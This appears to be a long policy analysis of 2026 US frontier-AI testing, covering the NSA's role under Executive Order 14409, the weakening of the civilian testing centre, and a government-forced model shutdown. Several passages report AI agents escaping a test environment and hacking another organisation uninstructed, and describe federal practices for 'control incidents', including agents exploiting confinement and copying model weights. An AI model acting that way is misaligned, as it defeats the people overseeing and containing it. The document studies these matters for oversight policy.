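Gottheimer and his co-sponsor, Mike Lawler, would give a security agency the strongest role, with mandatory reviews by the NSA. "We want access to all the models," the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, as DiMolfetta reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Wanting access is different from wanting to be the overseer, and some supporters of access are cautious about giving the intelligence agencies oversight. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for those agencies not to have early access to models useful for hacking and cyberdefence, and added that the Commerce Department should have a role too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026).

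Much of the industry prefers CAISI because it already has technical staff and agreements with the companies. Some people close to the discussions told CNN that CAISI was the only agency with the right staff and that the NSA's rules on sensitive information would complicate the work. Adler calls CAISI "essential" for tests that only a government can do, including tests for leaks of classified information, even though such leaks are among the best arguments for giving the work to a security ministry. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objects to the NSA's role in the June order. Under the order, the agency decides which models count as "covered" using what he calls "a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026).

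Uren thinks the intelligence agencies should obviously take part in assessing models, because they have deep expertise in cybersecurity and AI. But he thinks they shouldn't own the assessment, because the effects of AI are too broad and the NSA doesn't specialise in biological or chemical weapons.

Part of the case for a security lead is that the civilian alternatives are weak. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, shares responsibility for the order's classified benchmark with the NSA and the Treasury. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, notes that the Trump administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. If a government runs down its civilian agencies, only the security agencies will have the capacity to do the work. That is a practical reason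 to use them in the short term, but it has little bearing on where testing should sit once the government can rebuild the civilian agencies.

### Which risks need secret knowledge?

The case for a security host varies a great deal from one risk to another.

| Risk | What secret knowledge adds | What testers can do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Correct answers about design, and signs that a user is close to one | Test general physics and refusals |
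| Cyber-attacks | Unpublished flaws, details of military networks, adversaries' current skills | Measure attacks on simulated networks |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Records of past weapons programmes, intelligence on groups that want such weapons | Test laboratory skills and published science |
| Misaligned behaviour | Little, except for models on classified networks | Study logs, training and behaviour in simulations |
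| Harm to consumers and rights | Very little | Test with affected people, and compare results with public law |

The case for giving the work to a defence or security ministry is clearest for nuclear weapons. In cyber, AISI's simulated networks show that a civilian body can measure a great deal, and secret knowledge is more useful for interpreting the measurements than for taking them. Biology is similar, but much of the relevant expertise is in universities and health agencies.

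Investigating misaligned behaviour requires a different kind of privileged access. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a system of AI agents had escaped its test environment and hacked another organisation. A benchmark of hacking skill can show that agents are able to break in, but to learn why these agents did so without instructions, an investigator needs their logs and training details. The developer holds those, and a security clearance doesn't give access to them. A clearance does help with models that a military uses on secret networks, because outsiders can't reproduce those conditions.

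Secrecy mostly hinders oversight of harms to consumers and rights. If a model wrongly refuses someone a loan or a benefit, that person needs an explanation they can challenge in public.

### What a security mandate leaves untested

The benchmark in the June order covers only advanced cyber capabilities. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wants it to also cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and a model's ability to do AI research by itself. His colleague Joe O'Brien points to models that companies use internally and never intend to release (Rosen and O'Brien, *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*). Companies usually deploy their most capable models internally first, often long before public release, so a process built around release dates can miss the most powerful systems when they matter most.

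Open-weight models are another gap. Anyone can download them and run them on their own machines, so a developer can't recall one after a bad result. In August 2026 the White House told developers that its voluntary testing programme wouldn't include open-weight models. On the same day Cairncross said he wanted the whole world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The NSA can still test an open-weight model after its release, but by then attackers can download it too.

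The omissions described so far are choices that a new order could reverse, but others follow from the purpose of a security agency. When the NSA set up its AI Security Center, then NSA director General Paul Nakasone said it aimed to understand threats to AI and provide more secure AI to national security systems and the defence industry, according to Defense Daily's *NSA Consolidates AI Security Activities To Enhance Focus, Nakasone Says*. That mission gives staff no particular reason to ask whether a chatbot manipulates lonely users or a recruitment tool discriminates. Even the Gottheimer–Lawler bill, which is broader than the order, concentrates on serious cyber threats and on chemical, biological and radiological weapons.

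The gap left by security testing would matter most under the plan for the Pentagon to lead tests of AI across federal, state and local government. A military tester could tell a city's welfare office whether an attacker could take over its new system. The office would also need to know whether the system rejects eligible claimants, and a security test wouldn't measure that. Moving the work to a civilian body would not fill the gap by itself, since the British and American institutes, both civilian, have narrowed their work towards security. The civilian body would also need a mandate and money to test for other failures.

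## How does US testing led by the National Security Agency work?

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns the defence of government computer networks, but section 3 gives the NSA a central part in deciding which new AI models the government should test before release. The section applies to "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold.

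### Who decides and who is consulted

The text of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, divides the work as follows.

| Step | Who is responsible | Whom they must consult |
|---|---|---|
| Build and maintain a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities | The treasury secretary, the defence secretary (through the NSA Director) and the homeland security secretary (through the Director of CISA) | The White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director), the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary (through the Director of NIST) |
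| Make the "determination" | The NSA Director | The National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the Director of CISA and, as appropriate, other defence department representatives |
| Design a voluntary framework | The same three secretaries, with developers | The same officials as for the benchmark |
| Give the government access to a model | The developer | Nobody |
| Choose trusted partners for early access | Developers and the government together | Nobody named |

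The Commerce Department already runs a testing centre, yet it is only consulted on the benchmark and the framework, and has no named role in the determination. The Treasury helps build the benchmark, but the NSA Director doesn't have to consult it about the determination either. Officials who must be consulted can object but can't stop the decision, and the order doesn't require the Director to answer or record their objections.

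*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the American law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the agencies building the benchmark as a consortium led by the NSA. The order names no leader and lists the Treasury first. The NSA probably does lead in practice, because it knows far more about hacking than the Treasury does and staff cuts have weakened CISA.

### Does one official set and apply the standard?

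The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard for covered models and decides which models meet it. The federation argues that without outside validation, nobody with the right expertise can catch errors.

The order requires the three departments to build the benchmark and determine the threshold, then adds, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA". The threshold is the only thing the preceding sentence requires anyone to determine. Taken literally, the Director sets the threshold, and the order names no particular official to decide whether a given model has reached it. A later clause has developers take that question to "the Federal Government".

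Most lawyers and reporters have read the sentence differently. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) says the Director designates individual models, and DiMolfetta and another law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2026), agree. On this reading, the three departments set the threshold together and the Director applies it. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) describes a different role for the Director, which is to control the sharing of assessments with developers.

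Neither interpretation gives both jobs to the Director alone, so the text does not fully support the federation's objection. But a weaker version holds, because under either interpretation the Director helps to build the benchmark and then makes the most important decision about its use, and nobody outside this small group of officials checks the work.

The threshold can determine whether a model is covered. In AISI's simulated company network, GPT-5.5 completed the whole intrusion in two attempts out of ten. A threshold of one success in ten would cover that model, but a threshold of five in ten would not. Officials who know a model's score before they set the threshold can therefore choose whether to cover it. If the threshold and the score are both classified, the developer cannot tell whether officials set the threshold to get the result they wanted.

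Wilson Sonsini expects the NSA's process to run as a classified intelligence function, without the usual requirement for American regulators to publish a draft rule, invite comments and respond to them. Cooley contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying models are public. Developers in Europe can therefore estimate how their next model will be classified, while American developers have to ask the government.

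### Thirty days and the trusted partners

Once a model counts as covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". These are selected organisations that get the model early, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which could be well before the public does, because the order sets no interval between the two releases. The order also sets no minimum period of government access, so a developer could offer three days and still be taking part.

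During this period the government has to protect the developer's secrets. The order mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure. Developers would be unlikely to hand over an unreleased model without such terms, but a nondisclosure agreement can also stop testers from publishing what they find. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models could become a target for attackers. It also warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

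Partners get early access so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. A water company that has the model a month early, for example, can use it to search its own software for flaws. The government treats these models as a danger to control, but in the same order the President tells CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

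The government and the developer together choose which partners get early access to a model, but the order contains no criteria for the choice. A security firm that gets a model before its competitors can sell the results, so officials can grant access as a favour. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria, which would at least let companies see why they were rejected.

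The last part of section 3 says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models. Just Security argues that the administration had little choice, because a compulsory scheme needs a basis in statute, the order invokes none that would support one, and the courts would quickly stop an attempt to run one without it. The clause applies only to section 3, however, and the order leaves every department's legal powers unchanged, including the Commerce Department's powers over exports.

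### What the government has delivered

The order gave the departments 60 days, ending on Saturday 1 August. The White House announced on Monday 3 August that it had finalised the voluntary framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The White House did not release the document or the measures that testers would use, and it gave no date for companies to start.

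*Секретные тесты АНБ, закрытый доступ и 30 дней в тени* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security website, reports, citing CNBC, that officials had discussed a draft with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers and invited companies to a private meeting about the next steps. The test methods and thresholds would stay classified, and developers would learn only what they needed to know.

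CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know, including which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose testers lost access to the newest American models for part of 2026.

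There is no public list of participating developers or covered models, and no public record of a completed review. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, spoke in late August of many conversations with AI companies, but he didn't name the companies or say whether any had given the agency an unreleased model. He said the NSA wants "access" to all models, but as DiMolfetta points out, the word could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy on a government network, or getting access to test the security of classified networks.

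The programme may well be running. A developer that had submitted a model would have commercial reasons not to say so, and the NSA rarely announces its work. But outsiders can't tell whether the programme has reviewed many models or none.

The NSA has good reason to keep its test questions secret. If it published them, developers could train models to do badly on them, and attackers would learn which flaws worry the agency. That reason doesn't apply to the testing framework. According to Antipov, the government had not classified the programme itself, so politicians and security specialists expected it to publish at least the general requirements. The government could explain how a developer applies, how long a review takes and who hears complaints without revealing any tests.

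### The AI Security Center

The NSA already had an AI Security Center, which it announced in September 2023 to bring together its existing work on AI security, Defense Daily reported. The head of the centre has at least two layers of superiors within the defence department: the NSA Director, and the defence secretary, who answers to the President.

Order 14409 doesn't mention the centre. The Director may use the centre's staff for the benchmark, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the order doesn't make clear who does what in such technical work. A separate presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, names the centre and directs it to help industry protect data centres and advanced AI, possibly through joint testing.

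In autumn 2026 the centre became the Super Intelligence Security Center, after an executive order directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices, published on 16 October, for companies whose AI agents get out of control during training or testing. The centre wrote them under its new name with CISA and CAISSI, the civilian testing centre.

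The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's rules or security measures. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that "uninstructed" excludes an agent following an attacker's orders. For example, it is an ordinary security failure if an agent copies files because it obeyed a hidden command on a web page, but a control incident if it copies them because doing so would help it finish its task.

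The practices are based on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their confinement. Under them, companies should limit what an agent can reach, watch especially for attempts to copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), resume work only when senior leaders accept the risk, and preserve the model and its environment for investigators. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want companies to share details of incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA's centre, and with the public as early as feasible.

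This work extends the NSA's role beyond the narrow cyber benchmark to loss of control. It also shows a security agency working with a civilian institute without taking it over. The agencies recommend that companies bring in independent external auditors. This is stricter than the NSA's own arrangements under section 3, because the order has no equivalent for the benchmark.

### How the government stopped a model

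By 26 June, less than four weeks after the President signed the order, the Commerce Department's export ban had forced Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5, then its newest model, over doubts about the model's safeguards. The department later lifted the ban.

Export controls restrict what foreigners may receive. A company that sells access to a model over the internet would struggle to keep every foreigner out, which is probably why a limit on exports became a general shutdown. DiMolfetta reports that parts of the NSA also temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, during the dispute.

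It is less clear who made the decision. The Congressional Research Service attributes it to "the Administration" without naming an official or citing a legal provision. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that the government can suspend a company's main product with little warning, using criteria the public has never seen. The decision can't have come from the voluntary framework, which the White House didn't finalise until August. The NSA may have advised on the risk, but there is no public evidence that one of its tests led to the shutdown.

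OpenAI faced milder pressure. On 26 June the company confirmed that it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations, according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). OpenAI said that this process should not become the long-term default, but that cooperating was the best way to get wider access. The general release followed in July. The administration had in effect tried out the trusted-partner stage before its rules were finished.

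The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes from the two cases that the order created an involuntary system of preapproval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The two think tanks agree on this point although they usually disagree about regulation, the foundation being on the right and the center on the left.

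A developer can't treat the NSA's invitation as an ordinary request, because it knows that the Commerce Department has already taken one model off the market. But calling this "licensing" overstates how orderly the process was. Applicants for a licence can normally read the conditions and appeal against a refusal, whereas Axios' *AI+ Government* describes a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

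For oversight, this combination is worse in one respect than an openly compulsory scheme, because officials who stop a company through private pressure may never have to show their evidence to anyone. A regulator that orders a company to stop has to state its legal authority and defend the order in court. The combination does have the advantage of speed, which matters if a model is dangerous. A voluntary scheme alone also couldn't have stopped Fable 5 against Anthropic's wishes.

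### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new group at the top of American AI policy, on 4 October 2026. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes his announcement, which says the group will coordinate the federal government's efforts to keep the United States in the lead. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. He and his colleagues report to the President and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

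Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and under secretary for research and engineering, is one of three vice-chairs. The others are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, is also a member, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. Michael and Hegseth, who is the NSA director's superior, therefore both help to shape the policy under which the NSA tests models.

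The charter is known mainly through a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed by the Hindustan Times. The Force's tasks are to assess the risks and opportunities of AI, review how companies report hacks and other incidents to the government, and recommend better responses under existing powers. Officials told the *Journal* that industry would remain the primary means of managing risk. The Force has 120 days to report, so its report is due around 1 February 2027. The President can then extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to an agency.

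The reported charter does not task the Force with testing models or reviewing the NSA's determinations. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that the President has not said what powers it will have. Section 3 of the order doesn't give the Director of National Intelligence a role either. Michael could take part in the NSA's determinations, because the NSA's Director may consult "other representatives" of the defence department.

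Clayton has been open about combining promotion of AI with safety. In a television interview a few days before his appointment, he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and compared AI with the early days of flight: "We promoted both aviation and safety at the same time." Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* also quotes him on the Securities and Exchange Commission, which he used to chair and which helps companies raise capital and protects investors.

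This is a dual mandate, and aviation is an awkward precedent for it. Congress ended the Federal Aviation Administration's in 1996, after a ValuJet crash in Florida killed 110 people. Clayton could reply that American flying became very safe during the decades when one agency did both jobs. A coordinating group also has more reason than a tester to weigh benefits against risks. The dual mandate becomes a problem if the Force also decides what the testers may say, and nobody has explained whether it does.

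The Force's clearest activity so far concerns the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September. Members of the Force met the companies on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by the end of 2026. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027. The government has announced no similar checks on the NSA.

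### The NSA's role and the seven tests

The NSA currently has ample expertise for its role in section 3 but few of the protections an independent overseer would need.

| Test | The NSA's position under the order |
|---|---|
| Legal basis | An executive order, which a president can revoke |
| Security of the head's post | The President can dismiss the Director at will |
| Budget and staff | Existing funds, inside the defence department |
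| Separation from buyers and users | None, since the NSA uses frontier models |
| Right of access | Depends on the developer's consent |
| Freedom to report | Classified benchmark; assessments go to developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Power to trigger action | No required response to a bad result |

The weak legal basis is a practical risk because a new president can rescind the order. President Biden signed his main order on AI in October 2023, and his successor rescinded it less than 15 months later. If order 14409 were repealed, the NSA would still exist but might lose its role in reviewing models.

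The NSA Director's post is no more secure. President Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh from it in April 2025 without a public explanation. A successor who expected to tell the White House that a favoured company's model was dangerous would have his dismissal in mind. The defence secretary can also give the Director instructions, and the order contains no exception for decisions about models.

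The NSA's greatest advantage over a civilian institute of about 30 people is money, but the order relies on funds that Congress has already approved. Work on the benchmark has to compete with the agency's spying and cyber defence, and the same superiors decide which gets priority.

The NSA has a clear conflict of interest because it already uses a version of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, while its parent department is fighting Anthropic in court over limits on military use of the company's models. A strict finding against Anthropic could look like retaliation, and a lenient one could look like an attempt to protect the NSA's access to Mythos. Even if the Director is fair, they have no way to prove it because the evidence is classified.

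One recent example bears on the NSA's freedom to report. On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement about frontier models and cryptography, the mathematics that protects communications and payments. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies assessed the problem with the companies and concluded that it posed no immediate and widespread threat, but they didn't identify the affected systems.

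The statement shows that the NSA can make a conclusion about frontier models public. It left out the details for a good reason, since they could have helped attackers. But readers cannot check the reassurance, and the agencies reached it together with the companies whose models had caused the concern. A warning that embarrassed the administration would be better evidence that the NSA is free to report.

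The order is weakest on what happens after testing finds a danger. If the NSA spent 30 days with a new model and found that it could shut down a regional power grid, nothing in section 3 would require the developer to fix the model or delay its release, or require a minister to respond. Officials who wanted to stop the release would have to persuade the company or find another legal power, as they did with Fable 5.

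## What happened to the civilian US testing centre?

Being housed in a civilian agency doesn't seem to be enough to protect a tester's independence. The Commerce Department's testing centre doesn't spy or fight wars, so it lacks the NSA's most obvious conflict of interest, and its parent body, NIST, is a scientific agency that develops measurements and standards. Yet in 2026 the centre lost two directors in three months and stopped publishing its assessments, and the White House planned to take over some of its senior staff.

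### A new name and a new mandate

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to work with the centre in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it CAISI in June 2025 and described the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. But the centre kept testing for much the same dangers, including cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons.

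The centre's instructions changed more than its tests did. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed CAISI to study frontier models from China and publish its evaluations of them. According to NIST, CAISI also had to compare American systems with those of adversaries, track the adoption of foreign AI, and look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' models. NIST called the centre a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". This gave CAISI a mild dual mandate, because it had to help advance American leadership and also find faults in American models.

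American developers kept cooperating with CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to fit the Action Plan. Three more companies signed up in May 2026, bringing the number giving CAISI early access to their models to five.

### What CAISI used to publish

One of CAISI's last reports before the halt covered DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The centre tested the model in April 2026 on nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Hong of the South Korean outlet Digital Today. It combined the results into one measure of capability and compared the model with leading American ones. CAISI found that the model trailed the US frontier by eight months, according to Digital Watch. DeepSeek V4 Pro was roughly as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. It did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, and was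 the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested.

CAISI had reached a similar conclusion about Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Moonshot released it on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it within the month. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematical reasoning. Such reports let readers track the gap between Chinese and American models using figures from a tester that sold neither. Both models are open-weight, so outside laboratories could download and test them themselves.

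These reports are weak evidence that CAISI was independent, though, because their finding that Chinese models trailed American ones suited both the administration and American developers. A critical report on an American company's newest model would have been a much harder test of its independence. The reports also had technical limits, because CAISI revealed little about how it evaluates language models, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

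### Two directors in three months

Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026 and left after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. His departure is undisputed, but the press reports that explain it name no official.

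If the reports are right, the White House objected to Burns's links with Anthropic because it was fighting the company, and a general rule against conflicts of interest had little to do with it. Burns had also worked for OpenAI, which does not seem to have troubled anyone. A government can reasonably worry about a director who once worked for a company he will have to test, but Burns no longer had a financial stake in Anthropic, and the government could have kept him out of evaluations of its models.

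His successor, Chris Fall, had held senior science posts in the Energy Department. He resigned in July after three months, and the administration gave no reason. A Commerce Department official said the appointment had been temporary from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November. The centre therefore had no leader of its own who could object if NIST or the department pressured it.

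### The publication halt

CAISI's announcement of its new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI disappeared from the Commerce Department's website in May. The department gave no explanation, according to Transformer. *The Wall Street Journal* later reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that White House officials had ordered the removal while they finished Executive Order 14409. Hindustan Times also ran the *Journal*'s story, as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

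The same people said CAISI received a more serious instruction in June, about a week after the President signed the order. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government put the order into effect. A White House spokeswoman replied that the whole administration was working closely together and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

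The halt itself is better established than the account of who gave the instruction, which rests on unnamed sources. Members of Congress asked about the halt in August, and the centre was still not publishing its research in November. NDTV's article on Fall's resignation mentions a published assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, but gives no date. If CAISI published it after the June instruction, the halt didn't cover every Chinese model.

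Officials could defend some secrecy, because detailed public results from another government tester might help outsiders guess what the order's classified benchmark contains. That wouldn't justify withholding a mathematics score for a model that anyone can download. The halt was also supposed to last only while the government implemented the order, but CAISI's reports did not resume after the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August.

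The halt also conflicted with the President's Action Plan, under which CAISI was to publish evaluations of Chinese models. The plan is a policy document, so officials could set it aside without asking Congress or announcing it.

CAISI kept testing models and sharing its results within government, but other officials didn't have to use those results. When the administration restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in June, Fall received a briefing on their capabilities, and his office seems to have run tests a few days before the models went offline. Transformer concludes that this work had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a programme that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies, even though the Commerce Department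 took part.

Some in Congress were meanwhile losing patience with the secrecy around AI testing. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that five senators wrote to the administration on 3 August about its restrictions on advanced models. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, and argued that a rigorous and predictable testing process needed a basis in statute.

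### What still appeared

NIST continued some public work on AI. In late July it introduced AI Technology Evaluation, a platform that grades models in selected areas using exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Exclusive data is useful because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. In October the centre also helped the NSA and CISA write their practices for AI agents that escape control. These practices advise companies on what to do but don't show the public how any particular model performed.

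The most substantial publication came from a private partner, Scale AI, which released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem that it had developed with the centre under a 2025 research agreement. The benchmark covers dual-use chemistry, meaning knowledge that could help someone make either a useful substance or a harmful one. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 questions in areas such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them.

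Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the benchmark. They answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, the models' assessments of how dangerous a question was often differed from those of experts, and the models usually answered even questions they had identified as possibly dangerous. Researchers had expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern.

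DualChem shows that the partnership could still produce useful public evidence during the halt. The government had chosen chemistry as the subject, and Scale designed the test to help officials judge risk. But Scale, which published the findings, has a commercial interest in the field because it builds testing systems for government and industry. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, said the government should analyse the results and make the policy decisions. The public can now read Scale's findings but does not know what the government's own testers thought of them.

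### Ten million dollars

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also received a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. The loan was spread over two years, which brought the centre's funding for 2026 to about $15 million.

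This is why comparisons with Britain differ. The estimate of one-eighth, which ABC News also gives, counts only the $10 million from Congress. Transformer includes the loan and says AISI has almost six times as much money. Both imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

The difference may already have affected the quality of the testing. Transformer found that OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with discovering several vulnerabilities, but credited CAISI with none, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. This is not conclusive, because companies choose which discoveries to mention and CAISI may have reported some in secret.

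Money also affects independence. Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, told a House committee in July that specialists in testing models could easily earn more in the private sector. A centre that can't match those salaries may have to depend on short secondments or on partners such as Scale. It also has to please whoever can find it extra money. A loan is less secure than a regular appropriation.

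### Closer to the White House

The centre became CAISSI in the autumn as part of the administration's switch to the term "super intelligence". NIST's web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), was renamed for the same reason. A larger change was apparently also under way, with three senior officials due to move to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross. In a report by The Information that Reuters relayed on 12 October, an unnamed White House official blamed problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. An unnamed Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two advisers six months earlier to help manage the centre, which would have been around the time Burns left.

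The account of informal reporting to a White House office comes from two former officials, who also asked for anonymity, in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which ABC News carried in November. The two reports rely on different sources, but both describe control moving towards the White House. One describes a transfer of three officials, and the other describes an informal arrangement. The White House did not answer the Associated Press' specific questions about CAISSI.

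Critics fear that officials could exert political control by altering or burying findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center objects that the administration treats model safety as a national security matter that requires secrecy, and that it doesn't explain its decisions in public. These problems are harder to correct because the arrangement is informal, and no published document sets out who may give CAISSI instructions or on what subjects.

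Others think the centre could gain influence and perhaps money, which is plausible given how little attention decision-makers had paid to it inside the Commerce Department. A test result that reaches the President's advisers before a decision is more useful than a better one that arrives afterwards. Kratsios has also said publicly that CAISI would benefit from more resources.

Both readings could be correct, because an adviser can listen closely to a testing body and still forbid it to publish. So far there is more evidence of control. Cairncross, one of the two advisers who would supervise the transferred officials, reportedly helped to impose the halt. By early November the centre had neither a permanent director nor a larger regular budget, and it had not resumed publication. But the plan to move the officials was less than a month old, so any benefits would have had little time to appear.

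### Bills to put the centre into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363), sponsored by the Republican representative Jay Obernolte, would establish the centre by statute and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June. Obernolte believes the centre will eventually need about $100 million a year, and he proposed an amendment for that amount but withdrew it. He said nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer also reports that House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million.

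The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISSI should leave NIST for another part of the Commerce Department. Two unnamed sources told Transformer that some lawmakers had considered moving it out of the Commerce Department altogether, to the Energy, State or defence department. They were concerned that the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth could conflict with testing for safety. Moving the centre to the defence department would give it closer access to military expertise, but its host would still have an interest in AI companies, as a buyer rather than a promoter.

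Obernolte and the Democratic representative Lori Trahan proposed a more ambitious plan in their draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would authorise $100 million for the centre and let it license the private organisations that audit AI companies. According to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026), the draft would require the largest developers to undergo two outside audits a year, but they would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws for three years, and most Democrats found that provision too broad.

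In September Obernolte, Trahan and eight other representatives from both parties asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. The House was about to begin a recess lasting through the midterm elections (FedScoop, *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats then won both chambers and that Trahan may advance another AI bill without Obernolte. H.R. 9363 had apparently gone no further by early December. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so the bill's supporters will probably have to start again.

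### How the centre does on the seven tests

| Test | Protection on paper | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | Officials renamed the centre and planned to move some of its leaders |
| Security of the head's post | No statutory term or protection from dismissal | Two directors left within three months; NIST's director has been acting head since July |
| Budget and staff | Congress sets the main budget each year | $10 million for a third year, plus half of a two-year loan |
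| Separation from buyers and users | Outside the defence department, but in a department that promotes industry | Presidential advisers reportedly gained a say in managing it |
| Right of access | Voluntary agreements | Five developers cooperated |
| Freedom to report | No independent right to publish | White House officials reportedly stopped its assessments in June |
| Power to trigger action | Nobody has to act on its findings | Its tests had little apparent effect on the Fable 5 decision |

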